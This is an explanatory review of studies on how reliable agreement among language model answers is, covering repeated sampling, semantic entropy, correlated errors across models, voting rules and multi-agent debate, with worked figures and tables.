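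Many errors also persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's responses agreed on a wrong answer for every student who ran the question, though faulty answer keys may account for some of these cases. Asking the smaller model to reason step by step helped more, reducing the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to find out why repeated runs agree on wrong answers. For each question, they used some of the runs to estimate which wrong answers GPT-4.1 tended to give. They then simulated independent answers with the same tendencies and compared them with the remaining runs. The simulations reproduced 81–93% of the agreement among wrong majorities on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five newer models, they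 reproduced nearly all of it. A stable tendency toward one wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of this agreement, although the simulations don't show what causes it.

Ding ran a smaller check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong. Sonnet was also slightly more accurate overall, by about two questions. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 14 of the questions they shared. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of these, about twice as many as Ding estimated would match by chance.

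In the audit, the students didn't record which exact version of each model they used, and their prompts varied. So Ding repeated the GPT-4.1 comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and recorded the model versions, both from April 2025. The two models were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1 again repeated its own answers more often. But GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the main audit included no models trained to reason at length before answering.

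Even weak agreement can save money. In Ding's simulations, a program that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples without making more errors. But sending questions with low agreement to a larger model worked badly, because the larger model was no better at the hard questions. Accuracy was at most 36%, compared with 40% from always using GPT-4.1 mini.

### Changing how a question looks

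Some agreement on multiple-choice tests comes from an option's position rather than its content. Ding gave both GPT-4.1 models 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The smaller model's majority answer was right on 50% of questions in the original order and 29% after shuffling, compared with 46% and 39% for GPT-4.1. With so few questions, the size of these drops is uncertain, but the majority answers clearly changed. The smaller model kept choosing the same content on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. If a program shuffles the options between samples, a preference for a position will show up as disagreement.

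Khanbayov and Kurban did something similar with their charts in eight styles, comparing asking about each style once with asking eight times about a single image. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Agreement across styles scored between 0.86 and 0.91 for the three models, 0.06 to 0.16 higher than agreement on a single image. Voting across styles was also about five or six percentage points more accurate. Changing the plotting software exposed more disagreement than changing the colour palette, the font or any other part of the style. So asking a question in a different form is a better test than repeating it, provided the change affects how the model reads it.

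Reliability also rose with agreement. When five of the eight answers matched, the shared answer was right 38–47% of the time, depending on the model. This increased to 80–86% when seven matched and 86–92% when all eight did.

The remaining unanimous errors are consistent with Khanbayov and Kurban's threshold, because a wrong answer can win by a wide margin only if the model's errors concentrate on it. In 27–31% of the categorical questions with a wrong majority, all the errors were the same answer, and in that case no level of agreement makes the answer safe to trust.

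Training a model to agree with itself can make this worse. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one model on its own majority answers in five separate runs, without telling it which answers were correct. On chart types they had left out of training, agreement rose every time, while the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 10 to 27 points. All the charts were synthetic and the models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may differ for other material.

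### Comparing free-text answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared answers written as sentences by grouping those that mean the same thing. Their program samples ten answers and uses a language model to test whether each answer implies the other. "It opened in 1931" and "1931 was the year of its opening" go into one group, and "it opened in 1932" goes into another. The program then measures how spread out the groups are:

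semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. This is the simpler version, for models whose token probabilities aren't available. If all ten answers mean 1931, the entropy is 0. If eight mean 1931 and two mean 1932, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. A version that treated every difference in wording as a different answer averaged 0.69. But the grouping can be wrong. In one example, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

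The method also works on longer text. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then asked the model those questions and checked whether its new answers matched the claims. This found false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception in training.

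Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this blind spot by collecting errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. A poor score was inevitable because they had selected the errors for not varying. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary but about as many of the consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve in this way, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

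Later work has not solved the problem. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when uncertain, which makes the entropy misleadingly low. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds information about token probabilities to semantic entropy, but still finds consistent errors hard to identify.

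### Reasoning models and the models of late 2026

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning with Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. The study compared the two settings in two sizes of the model on five tests, with eight answers to each question.

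Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 14% to 26% on AIME and from 65% to 77% on GPQA. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions with mostly wrong answers fell from 37% to 14% on average. These effects roughly cancelled out, so voting still achieved a similar share of the possible improvement on the MATH test. Agreement remained a good guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other tests, slightly lower than without reasoning. Weighting the votes by other signs of confidence, such as token probabilities or response length, did not significantly improve on a plain vote in any of Althoubi's 280 comparisons.

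Tests on more recent models show the same pattern with fewer errors. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), each model labelled 93 items in legal documents twelve times. Claude Sonnet 5 gave twelve identical answers on 76 items and was right on 70 of them, or 92%, compared with 85% accuracy overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 86% of the items where its answers were unanimous, compared with 81% overall. Unanimous answers were therefore more likely to be right, but only by five to seven percentage points.

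*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) looks at individual mistakes. For four of nine factual errors made by a DeepSeek model, three further samples all supported the error. The same happened with two of eight errors from a Claude Sonnet model. One of the repeated errors credited something to the wrong boxer, and the new samples changed the wording but kept the mistake.

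*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested the newest of these models on 1,700 multiple-choice questions, with the options in several orders. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer in every order on 81% of the questions, and about 21% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were consistent less often, and roughly a fifth of their consistent answers were also wrong. The models chose the same wrong answer even when its position changed, so a preference for a particular position can't explain these errors.

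## Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies make less similar mistakes than copies of one model, but they still fail on many of the same questions. When two of them both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance.

### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using answers from more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option MMLU questions. On a leaderboard from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test in which most questions have ten options.

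For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often their answers matched. They left out the other questions because two accurate models will agree on most of them by being right. On HELM, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. One pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Comparing these two models' answers would therefore reveal almost none of the errors they shared.

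This measure leaves out how often two models are both wrong on the same question. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and an answer they share is right 96% of the time. If both are wrong on 12% of questions, a shared answer is right 91% of the time.

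A measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, takes in both kinds of overlap. They call it CAPA, and it uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for option A, do the same for the other options, and add up the products. The average over all questions, c, is how often the models would match if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities.
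2. Work out how often two independent models of the same quality would match. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has n options, this is e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1).
3. Calculate CAPA = (c − e)/(1 − e).

CAPA is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 for models that always agree. If two models give the correct one of four options an average probability of 80%, their expected agreement, e, is 0.653. If their observed agreement, c, is 0.80, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Using probabilities also avoids treating two models as opposites when one gives an answer a probability of 51% and the other gives it 49%.

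Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. On both of their tests, more accurate models had more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with their simpler measure, even for pairs of models from different companies.

Copies of a more accurate model can be more likely to make mistakes together. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model each infer what a teammate in a cooperative game was trying to do. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. The errors that Opus avoided were mostly ones that another copy could have caught. When one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong half the time for GPT-5.4-mini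 and about four times in five for Opus.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Even unrelated models can tend to get the same questions wrong, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models get every easy question right, and each gets 60% of the hard ones right independently of the other. If half the questions are hard, each model is right on 80% of all questions, but there are 8% that both get wrong. That is twice the 4% we would expect if their mistakes were independent across all questions.

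Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this objection to both 2025 studies (Garg had worked on one). They reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

But the analysis has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that most models get wrong because of a popular myth counts as difficult. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, although these models probably share much of their training. The excess reappeared as they added models from other companies, because some of those correctly answered questions that OpenAI's got wrong. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently detailed account of the questions can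 explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show whether the models share blind spots or the questions are just hard.

The dispute over whether shared mistakes come from the models or from the question matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether to trust an answer. If three models give the same wrong date for a bridge, the date is wrong either way. A differently trained model might correct a blind spot the three share, but it probably won't help with a question that is too hard for all models.

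In forecasting, models' errors can correlate simply because events are hard to predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about events, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defines a model's error as the probability the model gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters correctly gave an event a 30% chance and it happened, both would have an error of −0.7. Some of the reported correlation would therefore remain even if the models made no mistakes.

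### Five models and five ways to vote

If separate models share many errors, a vote among them should improve accuracy less than Condorcet's theorem implies. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue that voting can't establish the truth without an external way to check the answers. They tested five models that anyone can download, from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures, and a pooled vote combined 125 answers from all five.

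The questions all had two possible answers. They came from four sets: 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 100 factual questions from a test called BoolQ, 100 short scenarios from Com2Sense that either make sense or don't, and 100 forecasts of events after the models' training had ended. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared five rules for choosing an answer:

- Take the most common answer.
- Take the answer that came with the highest stated confidence.
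- Weight each vote by its stated confidence.
- Weight each vote by how popular the model expected its answer to be.
- Take the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule is meant to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but only 80% choose it, so the rule picks Harrisburg, the correct answer. This works only if some voters know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake.

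No rule was consistently better than taking a single answer. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of one answer and then of a majority vote among 25 from the same model, at the higher temperature:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 → 29 | 61 → 61 | not given | 53 → 54 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10 → 12 | 74 → 80 | 63 → 39 | 50 → 49 |
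| GPT-oss-120B | 12 → 9 | 80 → 80 | 65 → 41 | 49 → 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28 → 25 | 75 → 77 | 52 → 28 | 50 → 50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21 → 20 | 70 → 70 | 76 → 77 | 52 → 52 |

Pooling the five models' answers didn't reliably help either. The models were much better at predicting the result of the vote than at predicting whether that result was correct, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

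These results are evidence that voting doesn't always improve accuracy, but they support a narrower claim than the paper makes. On the forecasts, each model did about as well as a coin toss. Under Condorcet's theorem, voting brings no gain in that case, even if every error is independent. The paper uses few questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and they were written to defeat AI models, so a majority of models will tend to get them wrong.

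Three of the Com2Sense results look like counting errors. GPT-oss-20B's individual answers were right 63% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 39% of the time. For that to happen, its answers would have to be quite evenly mixed on most of the questions where the majority was wrong. But changing the temperature altered the majority answer in only 1.5% of the Com2Sense cases, which suggests that the answers hardly varied. That leaves BoolQ, where voting helped two models a little and made no difference to three.

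In one respect, yes/no questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable. Every wrong vote goes to the same answer, whereas with many possible answers the wrong votes can be split among several, and the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of voting in mathematics to verifiers, programs that filter out wrong answers. This explanation is hard to accept, because Wang and colleagues improved results on arithmetic problems just by counting final answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own data also weaken it. They gave the models 128 problems from MATH, 200 times each, and the most common answer was right on 74% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, without a verifier. Their argument is stronger for the remaining problems. When a model's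 most common answer on MATH was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong responses. On 53% of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, the models settled on the same wrong answer.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. No choice was better than another, so knowledge could not help, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. The researchers conclude that models share built-in tendencies as well as knowledge.

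A shared preference for one letter would not explain this agreement. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) did find that one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered A to 81% of MMLU questions. But the string experiment measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which already allows for how often each model picks each letter. Two models that chose A 80% of the time regardless of the string would score about 0. To score higher, their choices must depend on the string in similar ways. The models may be picking a letter that appears in the string. If the characters came evenly from the 94 on a standard keyboard, about three strings in four would contain a capital A, B, C or D. A shared habit like this would be weak evidence that models hold the same false beliefs about the world.

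### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen tested a much larger and stronger group of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH, all 67 were wrong on the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model had answered. That is 5.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

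Chen compared this with a prediction based on pairs of models. The calculation gives each model a hidden score on each question and counts the model as wrong if its score falls below a cutoff. The scores follow a bell curve and are partly correlated across models. Chen set the cutoffs and correlations to match how often each model was wrong and how often each pair was wrong together. The calculation predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only about 2% of the problems. It was accurate for groups of two but increasingly underestimated shared failures as the groups grew. A small set of questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of a shared misconception.

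The 17 cases call for some caution. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for school competition problems. Chen left out models that reason at length, and a program graded the answers by matching them to the key. A mistake in the key, or an answer format that the program couldn't read, would cause all 67 models to be marked wrong at once. About ten such errors would explain the gap between the 17 cases and the prediction.

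A second experiment makes that explanation less likely, at least for code. Chen gave 18 models 63 hard programming problems, each with a known correct solution that the grader accepted. All 18 models failed on five of the problems, or 7.9%, about three times the rate predicted from pairs of models.

These counts depend heavily on the format of the question. When 52 models answered 130 GPQA science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. A panel of five AI models graded these answers. The figure falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough to count an answer as correct, and rises to 24.1% if all the judges must approve.

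Guessing explains at least part of the contrast. If eighteen models guessed independently at random on four-option questions, all of them would be wrong on only about one question in 180. Multiple-choice tests therefore make it look as if at least one model nearly always knows the answer. An agent writing an encyclopedia entry has no list of options, so free-response rates are a better guide to how often a whole group of agents would be wrong in that task.

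Models can make many unanimous errors on questions about reference facts, even in a yes/no format. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the features of 300 writing systems. On 172 questions (5.7%), all four gave the same answer and the reference database had the opposite one.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, without internet access. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. The models are therefore less likely to have seen the answers in training than with the usual benchmarks, so the test gives a clearer picture of how reliable a vote among models is.

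When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the models make the same mistakes.

That is true for someone who already knows to use Gemini. But the average model scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Someone who picked a model at random would have gained almost ten percentage points, on average, by polling them all. Shared error was also only part of the reason the vote lost to Gemini, since two models that scored below 60% had votes that counted as much as Gemini's.

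Unanimous answers in this test were right at least 95% of the time, more often than the best model was overall. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, and the 95% figure assumes they picked the same wrong option on each of those 5. But the models all agreed on only about a third of the questions, and those were probably the easier ones.

Manrique and colleagues examined the questions that nearly every model missed, which few of these studies do. Some referred to a document that the models hadn't seen, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that may have come after their training. In others the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a concrete option. One question was ambiguous, another concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree, and one had an option that mistakenly read "thirty percent (10%)".

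### Why models share errors

Shared training data is the usual explanation, and a plausible one, but none of these studies isolates its effect, because the models also differ in size, design and later training. Kim and colleagues come closest by comparing models that share a company or design with models that don't. On the Hugging Face questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different designs gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Coming from the same company added about 7 points, and having the same design about 8. Chance would produce only 13%, so most of the overlap remains between models with no obvious relationship. The cause must be common to nearly all models or lie in the questions themselves.

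Closely related models can still matter a good deal in a small group. Ali had 24 small models answer 500 MMLU questions four times each, moving the options to different letters every time, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right all four times. After Ali accounted for overall skill, little shared error remained, and much of it came from two pairs of near-identical models, successive versions of Phi and of Llama. Checking for near-duplicates is therefore a sensible first step when assembling a group.

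Similar training methods may also help explain why models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, and that this trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. They also looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, and concluded that a different design may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They call this analysis preliminary.

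Difficulty explains why models fail on the same questions, but it wouldn't by itself make them choose the same wrong answer, because guesses would scatter. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, each with nine wrong options. If the models were guessing, about 23% of them would choose the most popular wrong option. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions, so the models were guessing on some of them, while on others almost all the models chose the same wrong option.

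A careful examiner can make a wrong option attractive by using an answer that a typical mistake would produce. But models also converge on wrong answers when there are no options to choose from, as they did on the MATH problems. The question itself can cause the mistake, for example by making a step easy to skip. In such cases, the models may have little in common beyond a mistake that many people would also make.

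Errors in the answer key seem to account for only a small part of the overlap. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a check of the answer key for a set of estimation questions flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly faulty. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Key errors probably matter more among the questions that every model misses, since a faulty key makes even the best models look wrong.

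These causes probably work together, and their proportions vary by subject. An editor without an answer key can't measure them directly, but the contradictions that Gorbett and colleagues use can reveal some shared errors, as a later section explains.

### What different models still add

A mixed group does better than copies of one model when its members are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy, on MMLU-Pro questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the copies and 0.42 among the different models. By the formula for effective votes, the three copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes and the three different models to about 1.6. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was ahead in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On MATH-500,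 where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

The advantage disappears when the members differ in accuracy. Chen also tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On the harder questions, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. On easier questions, it was 2 points less accurate.

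This makes it valuable to know which model is best, but finding out requires an answer key for similar questions. Scores on other tests help somewhat. In the Colombian study, the models that scored higher overall also scored higher in almost every area of law, so a user could have used the results for tax law to choose a good model for family law. When nobody has tested the models on a subject, or several have similar scores, a vote protects against picking a bad one.

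Choosing a different model for each question has gained very little in practice. Chen tried four programs that predict which of 15 models will be right. Perfect choices would have improved on the best single model by 4.4 points, and the most successful program achieved about a tenth of that. One of the four, GPT-5-mini, read a description of each model's strengths along with the question, and it chose the same model every time.

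A second model can also warn of a possible error without a vote. Ali found that two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 repeated answers from Qwen itself did, though Ali chose this analysis after seeing the data. Another model can sometimes expose a mistake that the first makes every time. On two-thirds of the Colombian questions, at least one model was right and at least one was wrong. An editor who looked up the law in those cases would have caught many errors that a vote would have let through.

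## Does discussion make agreement more reliable?

Discussion usually makes AI agents agree more, but in most experiments their final answers are no more accurate than a simple vote taken before they talk. Discussion is more clearly useful when the agents start with different information.

### How a debate works

Most of these experiments use a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set it out as follows:

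1. Each agent answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
2. The software shows each agent the other agents' answers and reasoning, along with its own previous response.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer, treating the others' reasoning as "additional advice".
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
5. The software takes a majority vote among the last answers.

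Researchers call this a debate, but no agent has to defend a side. (A later section covers debates in which each side must quote a source.) *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) notes that a language model has no built-in notion of another agent, so every system of this kind pastes some agents' output into another agent's prompt as more text.

Du and colleagues had copies of one model debate each other and reported better results on arithmetic and reasoning tests than with a single answer. The improvement could come from having several answers or from the discussion. Wang and colleagues had already shown that voting among separate answers can greatly improve accuracy. To find out what discussion adds, researchers need to compare the final vote with a vote on the agents' first-round answers.

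### How much of the gain comes from voting?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made that comparison with five copies of a small model. Their seven tests included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. These are the average scores for debates in which every agent saw all the others' answers:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
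| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Agents that voted after two rounds of debate were right more often than a single agent, but agents that voted without debating did better still. With Qwen, the gap between the two voting methods comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right on 99% of questions before debate and 76% after it. Across the other six tests, both methods were right about 73% of the time. With Llama, voting without debate did better on five of the seven tests. These results are therefore better evidence that debate adds nothing on such questions than that it does harm.

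A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, showed the same pattern on school mathematics. One agent scored 75.7%, a vote 94.3% and a two-round debate 94.0%. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate did better than voting on medical questions, but only by about two points.

### Why agents can talk without getting closer to the truth

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. Suppose an agent's belief about the bridge is like an urn holding three balls marked with the correct year, 1931, and two marked 1933. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it has a 60% chance of saying 1931. When it hears another agent's answer, it adds a ball marked with that year to its urn.

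If the other agent has the same belief, it has a 60% chance of saying 1931, which would raise the first agent's belief in 1931 to 4/6, or 66.7%, and a 40% chance of saying 1933, which would lower it to 3/6, or 50%. The expected belief after the exchange is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, the same as before. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Any one discussion may move the agent closer to the truth or further from it, but on average it does neither.

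The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so a correct answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. It also assumes that, on average, the agents that one agent listens to believe the correct answer as strongly as it does. These strong assumptions leave out the main expected benefit of discussion, which is that good reasons can persuade people. The theorem therefore shows only that discussion is useless if agents treat one another's answers as votes.

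Real agents came fairly close to this in the experiments. Choi and colleagues describe individual agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, although Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

Discussion can make the final vote less accurate even if individual accuracy doesn't change. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. Suppose they then copy one another at random until all five agree. Each agent is still right 80% of the time on average, but all five now give the same answer, so the final vote is also right only 80% of the time. If all five had joined the majority instead, each agent would have improved to 94.2%, but the group's vote would have stayed at 94.2%. Discussion can improve on the first vote only if right answers spread more easily than the number of agents holding them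 would explain.

Choi and colleagues tried two ways to help right answers spread during discussion. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Either change raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below a plain vote without discussion.

### How a group settles on a mistake

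An agent with the right answer may give it up because the others disagree, or because one of them argues convincingly for a wrong one. Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly stated a true answer, another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion, and the model acting as judge often chose the false one. When most agents make the same mistake at the start, each sees the others confirm it.

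Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three sets: common-sense questions, MMLU and school mathematics. The test was repeated five times. Two rounds of debate gave lower accuracy than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten groups on common-sense questions, seven on MMLU and four on mathematics. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 40% to 28%, for a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, but a group with one agent of each kind improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same test.

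The agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents to maximise a payoff that they would receive only for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

To separate the effect of talking from the effect of having a second try, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with self-correction. In self-correction, each agent revises its answer without seeing anyone else's, and the group votes at the end as usual. They used ten copies of a model, three rounds and two difficult tests, one of arithmetic with unusually large numbers and one of the harder MMLU subjects. Agreement here is the average share of agents that gave the most common answer. All figures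 are percentages:

| Model and test | Accuracy, revising alone | Accuracy, debate | Agreement, revising alone | Agreement, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 61.0 | 58.8 | 73.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 41.0 | 39.3 | 46.5 | 67.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 48.3 | 20.7 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 66.7 | 60.7 | 81.7 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 47.7 | 45.0 | 64.0 | 79.6 |
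| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 65.3 | 62.0 | 84.1 | 83.5 |

Debate was less accurate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. In the four rows for Qwen and Llama, debate also increased agreement, so someone who judged the groups by agreement would have preferred the less accurate method. Debate used two to three times as many tokens because every agent had to read the output of nine others.

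Debate did correct many errors. It more than doubled Qwen's score on the arithmetic problems from the 25.6% that a single agent got by answering once, but the agents did at least as well by rechecking their own work. Qwen scored even higher, 63.2%, when each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. Ministral's collapse on arithmetic seems to have a different cause from the other losses. Its agents agreed less after debate, and reading unrelated reasoning also lowered their score, so the long prompts themselves may have caused the drop.

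Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that at least one agent often had the right answer when the vote was wrong. On MMLU, this happened on 19% of questions for Ministral. They interpret this as groups discarding correct knowledge. But if ten agents guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 94% of the time, so some of these correct answers are probably luck. The arithmetic test is better evidence, because an agent is unlikely to guess a large number correctly. On that test, the gap between how often at least one agent was right and how often the vote was right ranged from 5.7 percentage points for Qwen to 32.3 for Ministral.

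### Counting the changes

Whether debate helps depends on how many right answers the agents lose and how many wrong ones they fix. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that on MMLU, Ministral agents gave up 14.8% of their right answers and corrected 17.7% of their wrong ones. These percentages are of different totals, so the higher correction rate doesn't guarantee a net gain. If 60 out of 100 answers are right before a round, the agents lose about 9 right answers (14.8% of 60) and fix about 7 wrong ones (17.7% of 40).

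If agents correct a share r of their wrong answers during discussion and abandon a share v of their right ones, accuracy rises only when the share of answers that were right beforehand is below r/(r + v). For Ministral on MMLU, r is 17.7% and v is 14.8%, so the threshold is 54%. At rates like these, discussion tends to raise accuracy in a group that starts out mostly wrong and lower it in one that starts out mostly right. The rates can change, however, because agents are more likely to abandon an answer that few others share.

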